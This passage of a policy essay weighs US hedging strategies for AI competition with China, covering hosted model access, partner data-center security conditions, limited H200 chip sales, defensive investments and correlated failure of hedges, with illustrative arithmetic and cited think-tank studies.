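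- Keep America's lead in models, chips and compute.
- Spread AI through the American economy.
- Make the United States the hub of the world's AI networks.
- Keep AI safe at home.
- Share the benefits among Americans.
- Share the benefits with the rest of the world.

A government can hedge by pursuing several of these aims at once, but they sometimes conflict, and it then has to decide which matters more. For example, a government might want to withhold chips from a country that could pass them on, in order to keep its lead, but also want to sell to that country to become the world's hub.

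Another RAND paper, *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), relies on the general-purpose picture alone. It describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, not a sprint to build AGI.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) accepts that there may be both a sprint and a marathon, and asks who would win the marathon. The answer depends on how much of AI's benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson expects such incidents to be common, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. In a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing AI agents.

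Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to each of two countries, and one starts a year earlier. If accidents reduce that benefit by 30 a year for the leader and 15 for the follower, the follower's total gain will overtake the leader's a little under six years after the leader started. A country that manages accidents well can therefore come second and still gain more, provided the leader doesn't use those six years to achieve dominance. Jackson's argument applies to futures between abundance and catastrophe, so this strategy hedges against losing the race but not against every version of the weapon picture.

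Frelinger and Mueller address the military danger more directly. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to quickly counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. The idea comes from the Cold War, when each side became safer once its forces could survive an attack.

An anonymous review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), raises the good objection that resilience may not be enough if a rival's AI keeps improving itself. If the rival's ability to attack doubles every four months, a defense that takes a year to install has to withstand an attack eight times as strong as the one that prompted it. The review also questions whether Rideout would be cheap, because it involves new agencies, backup facilities and engineers who could otherwise work on better AI. Beijing might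 also take the preparations as a sign that Washington expected a fight.

Mazarr tries to reduce that last risk by adding restraint, in a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. The strategy depends on AI advancing through many small, uneven steps, and Mazarr concedes that a single sharp threshold could change the situation.

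In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd want leaders to prepare for disruptive events whether they expect a lot from AI or very little. Despite the title, they don't argue for treating AI as a weapon. In exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' advice also depended partly on how they defined AGI. If real officials would behave the same way, they should agree on plans and definitions before a crisis.

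Most of these strategies cover what a country does at home, so they don't determine how many chips it should sell. A government needs more specific hedges to decide that.

### Hosted access that the provider can withdraw

Chicago Policy Review predicts that hosted access to American models will lead to tiers of capability, with close allies getting better models sooner and other partners getting limited or closely monitored ones. It compares this to arms exports, where the United States has sometimes kept its most advanced equipment for itself.

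The main drawback of tiered access is that it can weaken allies' trust. To preserve that trust, Chicago Policy Review suggests agreeing in advance on what determines each ally's tier, when Washington may restrict access and how to protect the ally from a sudden cutoff. In return, allies would accept common security standards, report incidents and limit who else can use the models.

These guarantees weaken the hedge somewhat. If Washington promises 90 days' notice, a hostile user in an allied country could have 90 days to do damage. Washington could sensibly give notice before restricting a whole country but let providers close individual accounts at once.

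Hosted access can fail through distillation, in which others train their own models on the hosted model's outputs. It also gives Washington little influence once an open-weight model is good enough to replace the hosted one. The best open models are only months behind, so American companies have to keep improving their hosted models for the threat of withdrawing access to be effective.

### Partner data centers with security conditions

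A seller of chips to a partner's data center can require guards, inspections, checks on tenants and limits on moving the chips. These conditions keep most of the commercial benefit of diffusion and make it harder for China to use the chips.

The conditions make projects slower and more expensive, and they clash with what many partners want. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that more countries are seeking control over how companies build and use AI within their borders. It also predicts that America will have less opportunity to shape the spread of AI. Washington can therefore probably demand more now than later, but a partner that resents the terms may look for another supplier when it can.

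The most likely failure is that China gradually gains the use of chips sent to partner countries. IFP expected roughly 1.7 million B300-equivalents to go to these countries in 2026. If 5% of them ended up serving China, it would gain about 86,000, more than half of what IFP expected Chinese companies to make that year. This can be hard to detect because a company renting the chips can hide its owners behind shell companies.

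Inspectors would have to catch leaks of a few percent, and Washington would have to be willing to cut off a valuable customer when they found one. A useful precaution is to supply a large site in stages, releasing each batch of chips only after inspectors have checked the previous one. This gives the partner more to lose by cheating and lowers the stakes of each decision for Washington.

### Limited sales of older chips

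The January 2026 rule on the H200 was meant as a hedge that would keep Chinese developers on American software while limiting what they could do with it.

The two aims are hard to achieve together. By IFP's figures, China gains about 443,000 B300-equivalents of compute a year from its own factories and smuggling. If officials capped sales at 10% of that, Nvidia could sell China about 44,000 B300-equivalents a year, or 177,000 H200s. At a guessed price of $30,000 each, the H200s would bring in about $5.3 billion, less than a twentieth of Nvidia's total revenue in a single quarter of 2026.

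A cap strict enough to protect the lead therefore recovers little of the business lost through denial. Its main commercial benefit would have to be keeping Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software, which Beijing has worked to prevent. A looser cap would bring in more revenue but also give China more compute.

So few H200s reached China in 2026 that the policy of limited sales was, in practice, close to denial. This makes limited sales look like the weakest of these hedges. They would be more attractive if Chinese factories could already meet most of the demand, since American chips would then mostly replace Chinese ones.

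### Defenses that help in either picture

Hackers already attack hospitals and power grids, so better security is useful even if AI never becomes a decisive weapon. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest using AI to test the networks of schools, hospitals and small businesses, paying experts who find flaws, and screening orders for synthetic biology materials. They expect this to be far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, though they don't estimate the cost.

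The common label "no-regret" fits spending on defenses only if their everyday benefits cover their cost. Suppose defenses cost 5 and would cut the loss from diffusion from 100 to 60 if AI is a weapon. They are worth buying when p, the probability that AI is a weapon, is above 5/40, or 12.5%. If they also prevent losses of 3 from ordinary crime, their net cost falls to 2 and the threshold to 5%. If they prevent crime losses of 5 or more, the government should buy them whatever it thinks about AI.

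Some ways of strengthening defenses do depend on which picture is true. In *AI as Normal Technology*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting competition and open models so that more defenders have good tools. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

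This hedge is most likely to fail because nobody carries it out. One department can ban exports by issuing a rule, but better defenses need money from Congress and work by thousands of hospitals, utilities and local governments. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is one reason governments underinvest in resilience. A government that relaxed its export controls expecting to build better defenses, and then didn't build them, would be as exposed as if it had chosen pure diffusion.

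### Hedges that fail together

Combining hedges helps most when they fail for different reasons. Hosted access and partner data centers, for example, both depend on keeping model weights secret, so the same theft could defeat both. If each had a 30% chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail only 9% of the time. If every failure came from a theft that defeated both, they would fail together 30% of the time.

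Limits on chips and better network defenses would still hinder someone who had stolen the weights. A government that relies on hosted models should therefore keep the chip limits and pay for better defenses, even if it considers theft unlikely.
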